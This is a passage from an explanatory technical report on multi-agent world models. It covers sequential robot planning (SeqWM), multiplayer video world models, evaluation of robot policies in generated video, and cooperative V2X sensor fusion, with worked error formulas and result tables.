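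Robots have a further reason to share plans, because their bodies affect one another directly. *Building Better Multi-Agent Systems* (Cavolowsky, 2025) gives the example of two quadcopters (small four-rotor helicopters) carrying one heavy load. The air each pushes down disturbs the other, messages between them arrive late, and both have to lift in step to keep the load steady.

### How each robot plans

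A SeqWM robot first compresses its observation into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state. From this state, a possible action and the message from the robots ahead, its model predicts the next latent state and the team's reward. It never reconstructs the full observation. The robot also has an actor, a network that suggests actions, and a critic, a network that estimates future reward. At each step, planning works as follows:

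1. The robot draws 512 random action sequences, each three steps long, and takes another 24 from its actor.
2. Its world model rolls out every sequence, given the message from the robots ahead.
3. The robot scores each rollout by the predicted rewards of the three steps plus the critic's estimate of what follows.
4. It keeps the 64 best sequences and computes their weighted average and spread. A sequence with value V has the weight exp(0.5·(V − V_max)), where V_max is the best value, so a sequence that scores two points below the best counts for about 37% as much.
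5. It draws new sequences around that average and repeats the process, for six rounds in all. An optional rule stops the search earlier, once the distribution of sequences hardly changes from one round to the next.
6. The robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan and sends the whole plan to the next robot.

The method is a variant of model predictive path integral control, which dates from 2015. Zhao and colleagues also smooth the random sequences over time, because abrupt commands wear out a robot's joints. With six rounds, each robot runs about 3,200 short rollouts per step, which takes 12.8 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card. The time grows almost in proportion to the horizon, so the 15-step horizon that MetaMind used in StarCraft would take roughly 60 milliseconds. Stopping early lowers performance by about 5.9% on a bottle-opening task. Zhao and colleagues give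 the reduction in time as 57.3% in one place and 27.3% in another.

Having the robots plan one after another keeps each search small. An action of one robot hand consists of up to 26 numbers, so a three-step plan has up to 78, and a joint plan for two hands would have twice as many. But the lead robot has no partner's plan to read, so its expectations of its partners come from training. It also can't revise its plan within the same step after seeing theirs.

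The line also needs fewer messages than a model that connects every robot to every other. Zhao and colleagues calculate that n robots with a horizon of H and messages of size d send nHd numbers per planning step. A team that planned with MARIE's model in K rounds would send n²KHd, which is 30 times as much for five robots and six rounds. The comparison is hypothetical because MARIE's units don't plan with their model during a battle. The size d also depends on n, since every SeqWM message has a slot for each robot in the team.

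### Late and lost messages

SeqWM prepares the robots for failed communication in two ways. During training, it shuffles the order of the robots and randomly lets each one skip communication, so the models learn to predict with missing inputs. During the task, each robot stores the latest plan it received. If the next message doesn't arrive, the robot uses the stored prediction for the present moment in place of the state its partner just observed.

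If the partner did what it planned, this substitute is off by the partner's one-step error after one lost message, and the error compounds over further losses as in any rollout. With a one-step error of 0.01 and L = 1.1, the bound is 0.033 after three lost messages, and then the stored plan runs out. However, the partner replans at every step and may choose a different action from the one it sent. The stored plan can then be badly wrong even if the partner's model is perfect.

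The cache also means that the last robot in the line doesn't have to wait for all the others to finish planning. SeqWM's robots all plan at a fixed rate and read the newest plan in the cache, so the time per decision hardly depends on team size. But this partly brings back the problem of the shared account, because a robot may act on a plan that the robot ahead has just replaced. Delays can also add up along the line. If each robot took one control step to forward a plan, the lead robot's plan would be four steps old when it reached the fifth robot, and a three-step plan would already have expired.

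Zhao and colleagues report no experiment in which they cut off messages during a task, so the benefit of the masking and the cache remains untested. They did train models that never exchange messages, and these predicted the movements of two robot hands much less accurately. Messages therefore carry useful information, but results from models trained without them are little evidence of how a team copes when messages suddenly stop.

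### When an earlier robot's plan is wrong

A wrong prediction by the lead robot enters the rollouts of every robot behind it. Suppose that each robot adds an error ε of its own and also picks up k times the sum of the errors of all the robots ahead. The error of the robot in position i is then

E(i) = ε(1 + k)^(i−1).

With k = 0.3, the second robot's error is 1.3ε, the fifth's is 2.9ε and the twentieth's would be 1.3¹⁹ε, or about 146ε. Error grows with position in the line as it does with the number of steps in a rollout. If each robot responded to the average error of the robots ahead instead of the sum, no error would exceed 1.43ε, however long the line. Which case is closer to SeqWM depends on what its networks have learned, and a test with two robots can't distinguish between the two cases.

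Errors in the predicted movements may not be random. A robot bases the plan it sends on the best-looking of hundreds of candidates, so the predicted outcome is probably too optimistic. If the lead robot overestimates how fast it will clear a doorway, the next robot will plan to arrive too soon.

Training can correct part of this. SeqWM updates the models in order, and each robot's model learns from the latest predictions of the robots ahead, with what actually happened next as its target. If the lead robot's predictions about the doorway are regularly too optimistic, the next robot's model can learn to allow for that, but not for a failure that never occurred in training, such as a jammed wheel.

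When a robot fails to carry out its plan, the others find out by re-anchoring at the next step, when they observe where the robot really is and, if the link works, receive a new plan from it. The mistaken plan guides them only briefly. This correction comes soon enough when two robots push a box, since they can make up for a slightly wrong push, but it may come too late when two robots approach a narrow doorway at speed, because neither can stop at once. SeqWM does not separately check that the combined plans are free of collisions before the robots act.

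### Tests in simulation

Zhao and colleagues compared SeqWM with four other methods. HASAC and MAPPO learn without a world model, MAT has agents choose their actions in order without predicting the results, and MARIE is the StarCraft system. The six tasks in Bi-DexHands, a simulation of two robot hands each controlled by its own agent, included throwing and catching an object, taking the cap off a pen and opening scissors. SeqWM learned faster and reached a higher final return than the others on all six. On several tasks it came close to the best possible result within two to four million simulated steps. It was the only method that learned to open a bottle, holding it with one hand and unscrewing the cap with the other. In one catching task, the receiving hand began to move before the object fell.

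These comparisons don't separate the benefit of testing actions from the benefit of better training. Another experiment separates the two more directly by removing either the planner or the actor. Without the planner, the robot carries out the action its actor suggests. The table shows the average return for each task.

| Task | Planner and actor | Planner alone | Actor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a bottle | 480.4 | 420.3 | 372.5 |
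| Catching, hands side by side | 47.9 | 43.0 | 40.6 |
| Catching underarm | 30.5 | 28.4 | 27.5 |
| Passing an object over | 50.1 | 46.1 | 30.5 |
| Taking the cap off a pen | 221.5 | 190.1 | 163.8 |
| Opening scissors | 686.3 | 634.6 | 592.1 |

Removing the planner from SeqWM lowered the return on every task, by between 10% and 39%, so three-step rollouts were accurate enough to improve the choice of action. However, SeqWM's actor supplies the planner with candidate actions, and a policy designed to act alone might have lost less return without the planner. The critic also estimates the return after the third step, so the planner's success isn't evidence that the world model could predict a whole throw and catch.

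Zhao and colleagues also compared the sequential models with one joint model and with separate models that exchanged nothing, all with the same number of parameters. They trained them on 50,000 steps of random hand movements in the bottle task and tested them on 1,000 new steps. The sequential and joint models had similarly low errors over several horizons, which supports giving each robot its own model, at least for two robots. But random movements probably include little of a trained team's skilled handling, so the models may not predict that handling as accurately.

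The other simulated tasks used four-legged robots. In Gate, the robots had to pass through a narrow opening without colliding. In Shepherd, two robots herded a third, the "sheep", into a target area. SeqWM's success rate approached 100% early in training on both tasks. In PushBox, two robots had to push a large box to a target, and none of the four other methods learned to do it. SeqWM's robots positioned themselves on opposite sides of the box, and one slowed down near the target to avoid overshooting.

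With three, four and five robots, SeqWM still reached nearly 100% on Gate within four million steps. In the five-robot example that Zhao and colleagues describe, the robots formed a queue, and two slowed sharply to let the others through. In a separate test, six agents controlled parts of one simulated running robot, and the team's average return exceeded 12,000, which the researchers believe was the best result so far. For this test, the researchers cut the predicted states from the messages and kept only the planned actions, evidently because the full messages were a burden even for six agents.

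### Two robots in a room

Zhao and colleagues then ran the three tasks on two physical Unitree Go2-W robots, which have wheels on the ends of their four legs. To prepare the models for real conditions, they had varied the starting positions, target and floor friction in simulation and added sensor noise and small command delays. The doorway was one metre wide, so the robots could not go through together. One robot slowed down and waited, and the other moved aside after passing through to leave room. In PushBox, the box measured 1.2 by 1.2 metres, weighed about 6 kilograms and was too large for one robot to steer. One robot supplied most of the force while the other steered, much as in the simulation.

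These runs show that the behaviour can carry over to real machines, but not how reliably. Zhao and colleagues do not report success rates for the physical robots or how far their real movements differed from the predicted ones. The nearly perfect success rates on Gate and Shepherd therefore apply only to the simulator, which also supplied the models' training data. A test of reliability would need many repeated runs, including some in which a robot slipped or a message failed.

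The room also made it unusually easy to re-anchor each new plan to the actual scene, because eight cameras and a motion-capture system tracked the robots and objects in real time within an area of eight by five metres. A robot outdoors would have to work out its own position and its partners' from its own sensors, or fuse its data with theirs, so each new plan would start from a less accurate state. *COMBO* addresses part of this problem for agents that each see the scene only from their own position. Its agents first estimate the whole scene from these partial views, then simulate the actions of any number of agents on that estimate. This removes the need for an outside tracking system, but any object missing from the estimate is also missing from every rollout.

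### Larger teams, strangers and people

Five simulated robots are still few compared with a warehouse fleet. Cavolowsky lists large teams, consistency between the models of different robots and formal guarantees among the open problems. SeqWM makes some progress on team size but offers no guarantee that a plan is safe. Each robot also learns its own way of compressing observations, so only partners that trained with it can interpret the numbers it sends. A new robot from another manufacturer couldn't join the team without training with the others first.

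The robots also share one reward, so none of them gains by sending a false plan. But delivery robots from two competing firms might both want to go through a door first, and each could gain by announcing that it won't slow down. A robot that planned around such a message would yield whether or not the message was true.

People, unlike the robots, don't send out their predicted movements. The closest stand-in for a person in these experiments is the sheep, a small wheeled robot that always moves away from the nearest herding robot, and moves faster when that robot is closer. A model can learn this fixed rule from enough examples, but a person who meets two robots at a doorway may stop, step aside or walk on, and may do something different the next time.

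## Generated video worlds for several players and for testing robots

A video world model predicts what a camera or a player's screen will show, whereas SeqWM's models predict lists of numbers. People can watch a video model's rollouts, and a robot policy that acts on camera images can run inside them unchanged. Developers have built video world models for multiplayer games and for testing robot policies before running them on real robots.

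Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, describe a model of Rocket League, a game in which cars play football. It learned from 10,000 hours of two-against-two matches between bots, and it generates all four players' views at 20 frames per second. A rollout begins with a short clip of real play, which an encoder compresses into latent frames, grids that hold about 192 times fewer numbers than the images. The model then repeats four steps:

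1. It fills the next latent frame with random noise.
2. A network takes this noise, the last two seconds of latent frames and all four players' key presses, and turns the noise into a likely continuation in a few steps.
3. A decoder converts the new latent frame into two images for each player.
4. The new latent frame joins the two-second window, and the oldest one drops out.

To train the network, the researchers mix a real latent frame z₁ with noise z₀, which gives

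z(τ) = τ·z₁ + (1 − τ)·z₀,

where τ lies between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict z₁ − z₀, the direction from the noise to the real frame. Each frame in a clip gets its own τ, so the past frames are partly noisy too, which slows error growth as in Dreamer 4. Hu and colleagues measured the benefit with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real frames and is lower for better images. After four seconds, a model trained this way scored 10.7, and one trained on clean past frames scored 32.5.

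### Keeping one world behind several views

Two players who look at the same goal must see the same ball, and the model must keep track of a car even when no player can see it. Short context windows make it hard to track anything out of sight. MIRA's window covers two seconds, and that of Solaris, a two-player model of Minecraft, covers 1.2 seconds.

Enigma-AI's *Multiverse*, which its developer calls the first open-source multiplayer world model, generates a two-player car race. It stacks the two players' frames like the colour layers of a single image. In *Solaris*, Savva, Michel and colleagues (2026) instead placed both views in one long sequence, so the network can compare any part of one view with any part of the other. This should help because the same object, such as a tower, appears in different places on the two screens. They tried both designs on Minecraft and used a vision-language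 model, which answers questions about images, to check the generated videos. The table gives the percentage of correct results.

| Test | Stacked frames | Solaris |
|---|---|---|
| One player moves, the other watches | 77.1 | 68.2 |
| One player turns away and back | 53.1 | 62.5 |
| Both players turn away and back | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| One player builds, the other sees the structure | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| Views match or differ as they should after a turn | 49.5 | 71.4 |

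Solaris did better where the players' views had to agree, but not when both players looked away from each other. Savva and colleagues report that once players lose sight of each other, their versions of the world diverge.

MIRA also joins the views into one tall grid. A car that leaves one of the four views often remains visible in another, and Hu and colleagues report that it reappears in a position consistent with the other views. Their examples show a goal or a collision in all four views at once, but they give no overall score for how well the views agree. In a version with only one player's view and actions, cars that left the screen had often disappeared when the camera turned back.

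Other designs use a dedicated part of the network to represent the shared world. In *MultiWorld*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use one module to match each action to its agent and another to encode the global state, from which the model generates the views in parallel. They report better control and consistency than earlier designs in multiplayer games and in tasks where several robots handle objects. In *Streaming Multi-Agent Autoregressive Diffusion Model with World State Registers*, Mo, Li and colleagues add registers that hold shared information, which the model updates after generating each chunk of video. They train the registers against known information, such as each agent's status and an overhead view of the scene.

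Agora-1, which the company Odyssey released in May 2026, uses separate models to simulate the game world and to draw it. According to The Decoder's *Agora-1 turns the N64 classic GoldenEye into a playable AI simulation*, one model learns from the game's internal data how the players' actions change its state. A diffusion model then draws a view of that state for each of up to four players. An opponent behind a wall can remain in the state even when no view shows him. But training this design requires internal state data, which a physical setting such as a kitchen doesn't provide. And because all the views are drawn from the same state, they can agree even when that state is wrong.

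Odyssey claims that its Agora-1 model maintains a shared world state for all participants, but The Decoder's report on the announcement contains no measurements. In an essay on Odyssey's own website, *The Era of Multi-Agent Imagined Experience*, Guzel (2026) lists consistency between players who lose sight of one another among the "hard, unsolved problems". For driving, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes OmniDreams, a hybrid that generates the sensor images while a separate simulator handles traffic and physics.

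### Control, agreement and drift

*MultiWorldBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Solaris and a second two-player model, Gamma-World, on 495 Minecraft scenarios, and also ran the scenarios in the real game engine. It estimated camera movements from the videos and used AI judges for most of the other tests. Scores run from 0 to 100. The table shows six of the ten abilities tested and the average of all ten.

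| Ability | Real game | Solaris | Gamma-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player's commands leave the other's view alone | 93.9 | 40.8 | 48.4 |
| Both views show the same movement | 100 | 75.0 | 44.4 |
| Both views show the same block placed or destroyed | 86.7 | 32.5 | 36.7 |
| The change is still there when the other player returns | 86.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Two blocks placed at once give one result | 83.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 |
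| A building is the same after both looked away | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all ten | 91.7 | 20.9 | 21.4 |

The real game keeps one true state, so its scores below 100 probably reflect errors in the staging or judging of the tests. These shortfalls are small compared with the gap between the real game and the models. When the player returned, a changed block was still there in 43 of 50 cases in the real game, four in Gamma-World and one in Solaris. In some of the failed cases, the model never made the change, so those cases did not test memory. The building test checks memory more directly. The building stayed out of both players' views for 3.5 seconds, almost three times the length of Solaris's window, and neither model showed the same building again in any of 20 cases.

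The two-block test has the same structure as the two payments from one account. Two players place different blocks in the same spot at the same moment, and both views should then show the same outcome. A single-player version of Solaris showed each player their own block, so the two views contradicted each other, even though either could have been right alone.

Hu and colleagues measured how well generated Rocket League video follows the player's commands. They trained a classifier to recognise from 0.4 seconds of video which of nine keys the player was pressing, then divided its precision on generated video by its precision on real video that had passed through the encoder and decoder. A ratio of 1 means the actions are equally recognisable in both. A single-player model with one billion parameters reached 0.91, and across several models the ratio agreed closely with human judgments (a rank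 correlation of 0.93). The ratio was lower for keys that were rare in the training matches. This is a drawback for testing actions in advance, since unusual actions are often the ones an agent most needs to test.

The models also produce actions that nobody commanded. In about 40 minutes of human play, Hu and colleagues counted roughly 80 boosts and 30 jumps without a key press, about one every 22 seconds. A ball left untouched tends to start rolling towards a goal, because play in the training matches rarely stopped. An agent that compares an action with doing nothing needs accurate rollouts of both, or it will misjudge the action's effect.

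Drift over time looks much better. FID stayed nearly flat over five-minute rollouts, the longest that Hu and colleagues measured, and they say that rollouts have continued for hours without collapse. But this does not show that compounding error has stopped, because FID compares sets of frames, not each frame with what the real game would have shown. A rollout can score well even if the ball goes in a different direction than it would in the real game. In one generated match, the clock went from 4:54 to only 4:53 in the first five seconds.

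### Why a convincing picture is weak evidence of correct physics

A video model learns to produce frames that look like its training data. Mass, friction and grip force affect what happens next but are often invisible. A full carton and an empty one look the same until someone lifts them, so a generated video of a robot lifting either one can look convincing but be wrong.

A model can also produce better images but respond less accurately to actions. Hu and colleagues trained two models that predict pixels rather than latent frames. The one with the better FID (81.0 against 104.9) followed commands less well, with a ratio of 0.49 against 0.61. When they gave a model more training data, FID levelled off early while the response to actions kept improving. In Savva and colleagues' tests, Solaris had a better FID than the stacked design in all five tasks, but it was less often correct in the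 movement task.

### Robot policies in generated scenes

To test a robot policy in a video model, researchers start with an image. The policy chooses a movement, the model generates the images that would follow, and the policy chooses again based on those images. At the end, a person or an AI judge decides whether the task succeeded. The Waymo World Model serves a similar purpose for robotaxis.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested robot policies in generated video, using the company's own robots, policies and video generator. They fine-tuned the generator, Veo 2, on robot recordings to predict four camera views from a sequence of planned robot poses. Eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot attempted five tasks, such as putting grapes into a box, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction.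 Human judges scored eight-second rollouts. In total, the team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials.

They report that the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately and that its predicted success rates, although too low, correlated strongly with the real ones. They also tested their best version after four kinds of change to the scene: a new background, a small or large distracting object, or an unfamiliar object to handle. In these tests, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86. The rank error was 0.06, meaning that the worst misordering involving each condition reflected a real difference of six percentage points on average. If the correlation rests on only four points, one for each kind of change, unrelated numbers would correlate at least as strongly about 7% of the time, so it is weaker evidence than the number of trials suggests.

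The simulator also predicted two dangerous actions that the team then reproduced with real props. The robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it left scissors inside a laptop it was told to close. Finding such cases is useful even with an imperfect model, because a false alarm leads only to a careful check. These examples don't show how many dangerous actions the simulator would miss.

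*WorldGym* (2025) ran the same kind of test with a vision-language model as the judge. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeated the test in five world models, using three policies, 17 tasks, ten starting images per task and three attempts from each image, for a total of 1,530 rollouts per world model. The judge received only the first, middle and last images of each rollout, so it could miss an object that vanished and came back in between. The real success rates were averages for each task from earlier trials, so the comparison can't show which individual rollouts were wrong.

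*GigaWorld-1* (2026) compared seven world models on eight tasks in more than 324,000 rollouts. It found that agreement with real results depended on the training data, the model's memory and how it represents actions, among other choices. The paper's own model beat strong alternatives by 14.9% on its main measure of agreement.

A simulator that matches real results for one set of policies may not match them for another. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits an error in the generated images. That risk is greatest when the policy was trained inside such a simulator. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains policies this way, so it tests them on real robot arms as well as in WorldGym.

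### Ranking policies and clearing a single action

The Gemini Robotics paper includes a rollout in which an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. An error like this can make a failure look like a success, but the paper doesn't report how often the simulator showed a success that did not happen. Readers can't work that out from success rates alone. If a policy succeeded in 60 of 80 real trials and in 50 of the 80 matching rollouts, between 0 and 20 of those 50 simulated successes could be false.

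A simple model shows why a good ranking can hide many false successes. Let p be a policy's real success rate. Let h be the chance that a rollout shows success when the real attempt would succeed, and f the chance that it shows success when the real attempt would fail. The predicted success rate is then

h·p + f·(1 − p) = f + (h − f)·p.

If h and f are the same for every policy and h is larger than f, the predicted success rate rises with the real one, so the policies are ranked correctly. For example, with h = 0.7 and f = 0.2, policies with real success rates of 50% and 80% get predicted rates of 45% and 60%. Both predictions are too low, as in the Gemini Robotics tests, but their order is correct. However, 22% (0.10/0.45) of the rollouts in which the weaker policy appears to succeed would fail on the real robot. That error rate may be acceptable for choosing between two policies, but not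 for deciding whether a robot should take a dangerous action, such as handing someone a knife.

The ranking also fails if the error rates differ between policies. Suppose the weaker policy often moves objects in a way that the video model wrongly shows as a firm grip, so its f is 0.6. Its predicted rate then rises to 65%, above the better policy's 60%.

In the Gemini Robotics trials, a single policy controlled both arms and received all four camera views. Two robots with separate policies would each act on their own generated view. If one view showed a box on the table and the other showed it on the floor, each robot could respond sensibly to the scene it saw, but the rollout would predict little about what the pair would do in a real room.

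## Vehicles that pool their sensor data

Two robots that act on different pictures of the same box will predict badly even with a good model, because every rollout starts from an estimate of the present. The recursion for error growth assumed that this estimate was exact. If the starting error is e(0), the bound after T steps becomes

e(T) ≤ L^T·e(0) + ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

With L = 1.1, ten steps multiply the starting error by 2.6. For a starting error e(0) = 0.1 and a one-step error ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.42. Halving the one-step error lowers the bound to 0.34, while halving the starting error lowers it to 0.29, so better sensing can help more than a better model.

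A parked truck can also hide a cyclist from a car's sensors, so the cyclist appears in none of the car's rollouts. A second car, or a sensor on a traffic light, may have a clear view. In cooperative perception, vehicles and roadside units send each other sensor data by radio, often called V2X ("vehicle-to-everything") communication. Most of these systems use LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points.

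### Raw data, features or finished detections

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, describe three forms of sharing, which differ in how much the sender processes its data first:

- In early fusion, partners send raw data. The receiving vehicle merges all the points into one cloud and runs its object detector on the result.
- In intermediate fusion, each partner's network turns its points into a feature map, a grid of numbers that describes the scene from above. The receiving vehicle merges the maps and detects objects in the merged map.
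- In late fusion, each partner runs a complete detector and sends a list of boxes with the position, size and heading of each object. The receiving vehicle merges the lists.

Sharing raw data keeps the most information. If two vehicles each receive only a few laser points from a distant pedestrian, neither may detect the pedestrian alone, but the combined points may be enough. Merging lists of detected boxes can't recover the pedestrian, because neither list includes one. However, raw data exceed the capacity of current vehicle radios, according to *SimBEV2X* (2026), and *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025) adds that combining raw data is sensitive to delay and position errors. Feature maps are smaller, but every vehicle must use the same feature-extraction network, which is an obstacle for cars from different manufacturers. Lists of boxes are the smallest and work with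 any detector, but they may be worse for recovering hidden objects and objects with few laser points, according to *CoInfra* (2025).

Message sizes vary widely within intermediate fusion. Yazgan, Abouelazm and Zöllner calculate that a full feature map of 64 × 100 × 252 numbers takes 6.45 MB (*Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception*, 2026). In their tests, methods that send only the parts likely to contain objects needed 0.79 to 1.47 MB. QPoint2Comm, the system in *Send Less, Perceive More* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reduces the message to 0.032 MB. It replaces each patch of the point cloud with the number of the closest entry in a shared codebook, and the receiver rebuilds an approximate cloud from these numbers. *V2X-DSC* (2026) reports good accuracy with 0.01 MB per link. Its method uses the receiver's own data to help reconstruct what the partner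 sent.

Researchers usually measure accuracy as average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalizes false alarms, with 100 as a perfect score. A detection counts as correct if the predicted and true boxes overlap enough, typically by at least 0.5 or 0.7 of the total area they cover. When the vehicles' positions are known exactly and their data arrives without delay, the form in which they share it can make little difference. In Guo and colleagues' tests on simulated LiDAR data, early and late fusion both scored 96 at the 0.5 threshold, and four intermediate systems scored between 87 and 96.

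### The gain over a single vehicle

Sharing sensor data clearly improves detection on two datasets from real roads. DAIR-V2X contains recordings of intersections from one vehicle and one roadside unit, and V2X-Real covers several of each. Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2026) found in *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* that adding the roadside unit on DAIR-V2X raised the average precision for cars from 68.5 to 75.6. For V2X-Real, they cite published scores of 21.2 for a single vehicle and 35.8 with sharing, averaged over vehicles, pedestrians and trucks. Both comparisons use the 0.5 threshold.

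The size of the gain depends on what the test includes. When Zhao and colleagues merged the three classes into one and ignored distant objects, sharing raised the score on V2X-Real only from 19.4 to 21.0. They had also trained that model on less data, so the test setup explains only part of the difference. Even with sharing, many objects go undetected. Under the official rules, their retrained system scored 64.8 for vehicles but only 23.4 for pedestrians.

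A vehicle also needs a partner nearby. In one part of V2X-Real, 27% of frames had no partner within 70 metres, compared with only 7 of 1,253 frames in another part. Zhao and colleagues cite a measurement on a large road corridor where about 6% of vehicles were connected. If ten other vehicles are in range and each has an independent 6% chance of being connected, there is a 54% chance that none of them is connected.

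Shared sensing helps more directly with testing actions if it improves predictions of where other road users will go. *CooperScene* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) measured this with three connected vehicles. When the prediction system V2VNet received data from two partners instead of one, its average error over the next five seconds fell from 3.56 to 2.91 metres. But its error over the first second rose from 0.54 to 0.76 metres, perhaps because the extra data interfered with how the system merged the vehicles' data. A second, more accurate system also benefited most when predicting further ahead.

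### Late messages and misjudged positions

Shared data can make a vehicle's picture of the scene less accurate. Xu and colleagues tested several methods on DAIR-V2X. They used messages that were 100 milliseconds old and added errors of 0.2 metres in position and 0.2 degrees in heading. The table shows average precision at the two thresholds.

| What the partner sends | Overlap of 0.5 | Overlap of 0.7 |
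|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.0 | 43.6 |
| Finished detections | 51.1 | 34.5 |
| Feature maps, merged in a simple way | 56.2 | 39.4 |
| Codebook numbers (QPoint2Comm) | 68.0 | 53.5 |
| Raw points, otherwise as in QPoint2Comm | 68.2 | 53.6 |

At the stricter threshold, vehicles that shared finished detections or simply merged their feature maps did worse than vehicles that shared nothing. QPoint2Comm scored about ten points higher than a single vehicle and nearly matched the version that used raw data. These scores differ from Zhao and colleagues' because the two groups split the data and ran their tests differently, so only comparisons within each study are meaningful.

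Geometry helps explain the difference between the two thresholds. A 4.5-metre car travelling at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds. Its old and new boxes then overlap by 3.1 metres out of a combined length of 5.9, a ratio of 0.53, so the outdated box passes the 0.5 threshold but fails at 0.7. Sideways errors matter even more, since 0.32 metres is enough for a car 1.8 metres wide to fail the stricter test. A heading error of 0.2 degrees shifts an object 50 metres from the sender by 0.17 metres. Together with a position error of 0.2 metres in the same direction, this exceeds the 0.32-metre limit.

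The receiver can correct for the sender's own movement if it has an accurate record of the sender's path, but this leaves other moving objects where they used to be. The receiver has to predict their current positions from old data, so it relies on a learned prediction before the first rollout begins. Yazgan and colleagues keep the corrected old feature map as a default and let a network add changes mainly near likely objects. With an average delay of 300 milliseconds, the default alone scored 62.2 on DAIR-V2X at the 0.7 threshold, and the network raised this to 64.0. A perfect correction, which used the sender's true current data, scored 66.0, so the network achieved about half of the possible improvement.

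The same system's score fell from 66.4 without delay to 63.5 with a delay of 500 milliseconds. LRCP, an earlier method, started slightly higher, at 66.9, but fell to 60.3. Position errors lowered the new system's score more than delay did. With a delay of 300 milliseconds, adding errors of 0.5 metres and 0.5 degrees reduced its score from 64.0 to 58.9.

Guo and colleagues also counted the errors that sharing introduced into detections the vehicle would have got right by itself. Even without added delay or position error, late fusion produced 1.1 false objects per frame that the vehicle alone would not have reported. A planner that treats such an object as real may brake unnecessarily. The researchers then used the shared detections to guide a simulated car, with delays of 0.5 to 1 second and position errors of up to 0.6 metres, and concluded that the systems were not robust to these disturbances.

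### What a real radio can carry

Many tests assume that a message of any size arrives on time. Wu and colleagues instead equipped their three vehicles and a roadside unit with commercial radios and measured how much data got through. They retrained six methods and scored each one twice, once with unlimited capacity and once with the measured capacity. The table shows the scores for four of the methods, with all three partners sending data and an overlap threshold of 0.5.

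| Method | Data per frame | Time to send | Score, unlimited network | Score, real radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 30 MB | 107 s | 75 | 23 |
| V2X-ViT | 1.0 MB | 10 s | 74 | 52 |
| ERMVP | 1.0 MB | 5.2 s | 81 | 56 |
| CoSDH | 0.18 MB | 0.9 s | 73 | 61 |

CoSDH scored lowest of the four on an unlimited network and highest on the real radio, because it sent the least data. Going from only the roadside unit to all three partners raised V2VNet's score from 42 to 75 when capacity was unlimited, but lowered it from 33 to 23 on the real radio.

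The message sizes and transmission times for ERMVP and CoSDH imply a rate of about 0.2 MB per second. At that rate, a QPoint2Comm message would take 160 milliseconds and a V2X-DSC message about 50. Xu and colleagues estimate 3.3 milliseconds for QPoint2Comm, but they assume a network 50 times as fast. A LiDAR that records ten frames per second produces one every 100 milliseconds, so only the smallest messages could be sent before the next frame, and several partners would have to share the channel. Even when Wu and colleagues cut the data to fit the radio's capacity, lost packets and delay lowered accuracy.

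### When ten estimates are worth less than two

Suppose that N vehicles each estimate a cyclist's position along the road, with an error of variance σ², and that the errors of any two vehicles have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²]/N² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

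The following table gives the result in multiples of σ².

| Vehicles | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.505 |

With ten vehicles and ρ = 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.55σ². This makes it as precise as the average of 1.8 independent estimates, and adding more vehicles could never raise that number above two. A system that assumes independence computes a variance of 0.1σ², which is too small by a factor of 5.5. If σ is one metre and the errors are normally distributed, the system would calculate a 95% chance that the cyclist is within 0.62 metres of the average estimate, but the true chance is about 60%. A vehicle whose planner relied on this margin would pass too close to the cyclist far more often than intended.

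Such correlations are common. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists among the causes shared maps, shared prior estimates, and data streams that already contain one another's measurements. Intermediate fusion is probably another cause, because vehicles with the same feature-extraction network are likely to miss the same kinds of object. The formula also applies to the average of an ensemble of world models trained on the same recordings. Weather services face a similar problem when they merge observations into a forecast model.

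The accuracy scores above wouldn't reveal this kind of overconfidence. Average precision depends on how a system ranks its detections by confidence, so it stays the same if every confidence value rises without changing the order. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends comparing actual errors with the stated uncertainty and treating a lasting mismatch as a sign of an overlooked correlation, a timing error or a wrong noise model.

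### Double counting and covariance intersection

The most extreme correlation arises when a report comes back to its source. Suppose vehicle A estimates the cyclist's position with a variance of 1 square metre and sends the estimate to vehicle B, which has no view of the cyclist. B passes it on, and A treats it as B's own observation. Combining two independent estimates adds the inverses of their variances, so A computes a new variance of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If the updated estimate makes the same round trip, the computed variance falls to 0.25, and after ten round trips it is 1/1024. The computed standard deviation is then about 3 centimetres, but the actual one is still 1 metre because no vehicle has made a second observation.

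Labelling every measurement with its origin would let A discard the copy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends that vehicles exchange the new information in each measurement where possible, instead of their complete estimates. But labels are hard to keep once a network has merged data from several sources, and they don't remove correlations that come from a shared map.

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann developed covariance intersection for cases in which the correlation is unknown. Each estimate x₁ and x₂ comes with a covariance matrix, P₁ or P₂, which describes its uncertainty in every direction. The method combines them with a weight ω between 0 and 1:

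P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹,

x = P(ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂).

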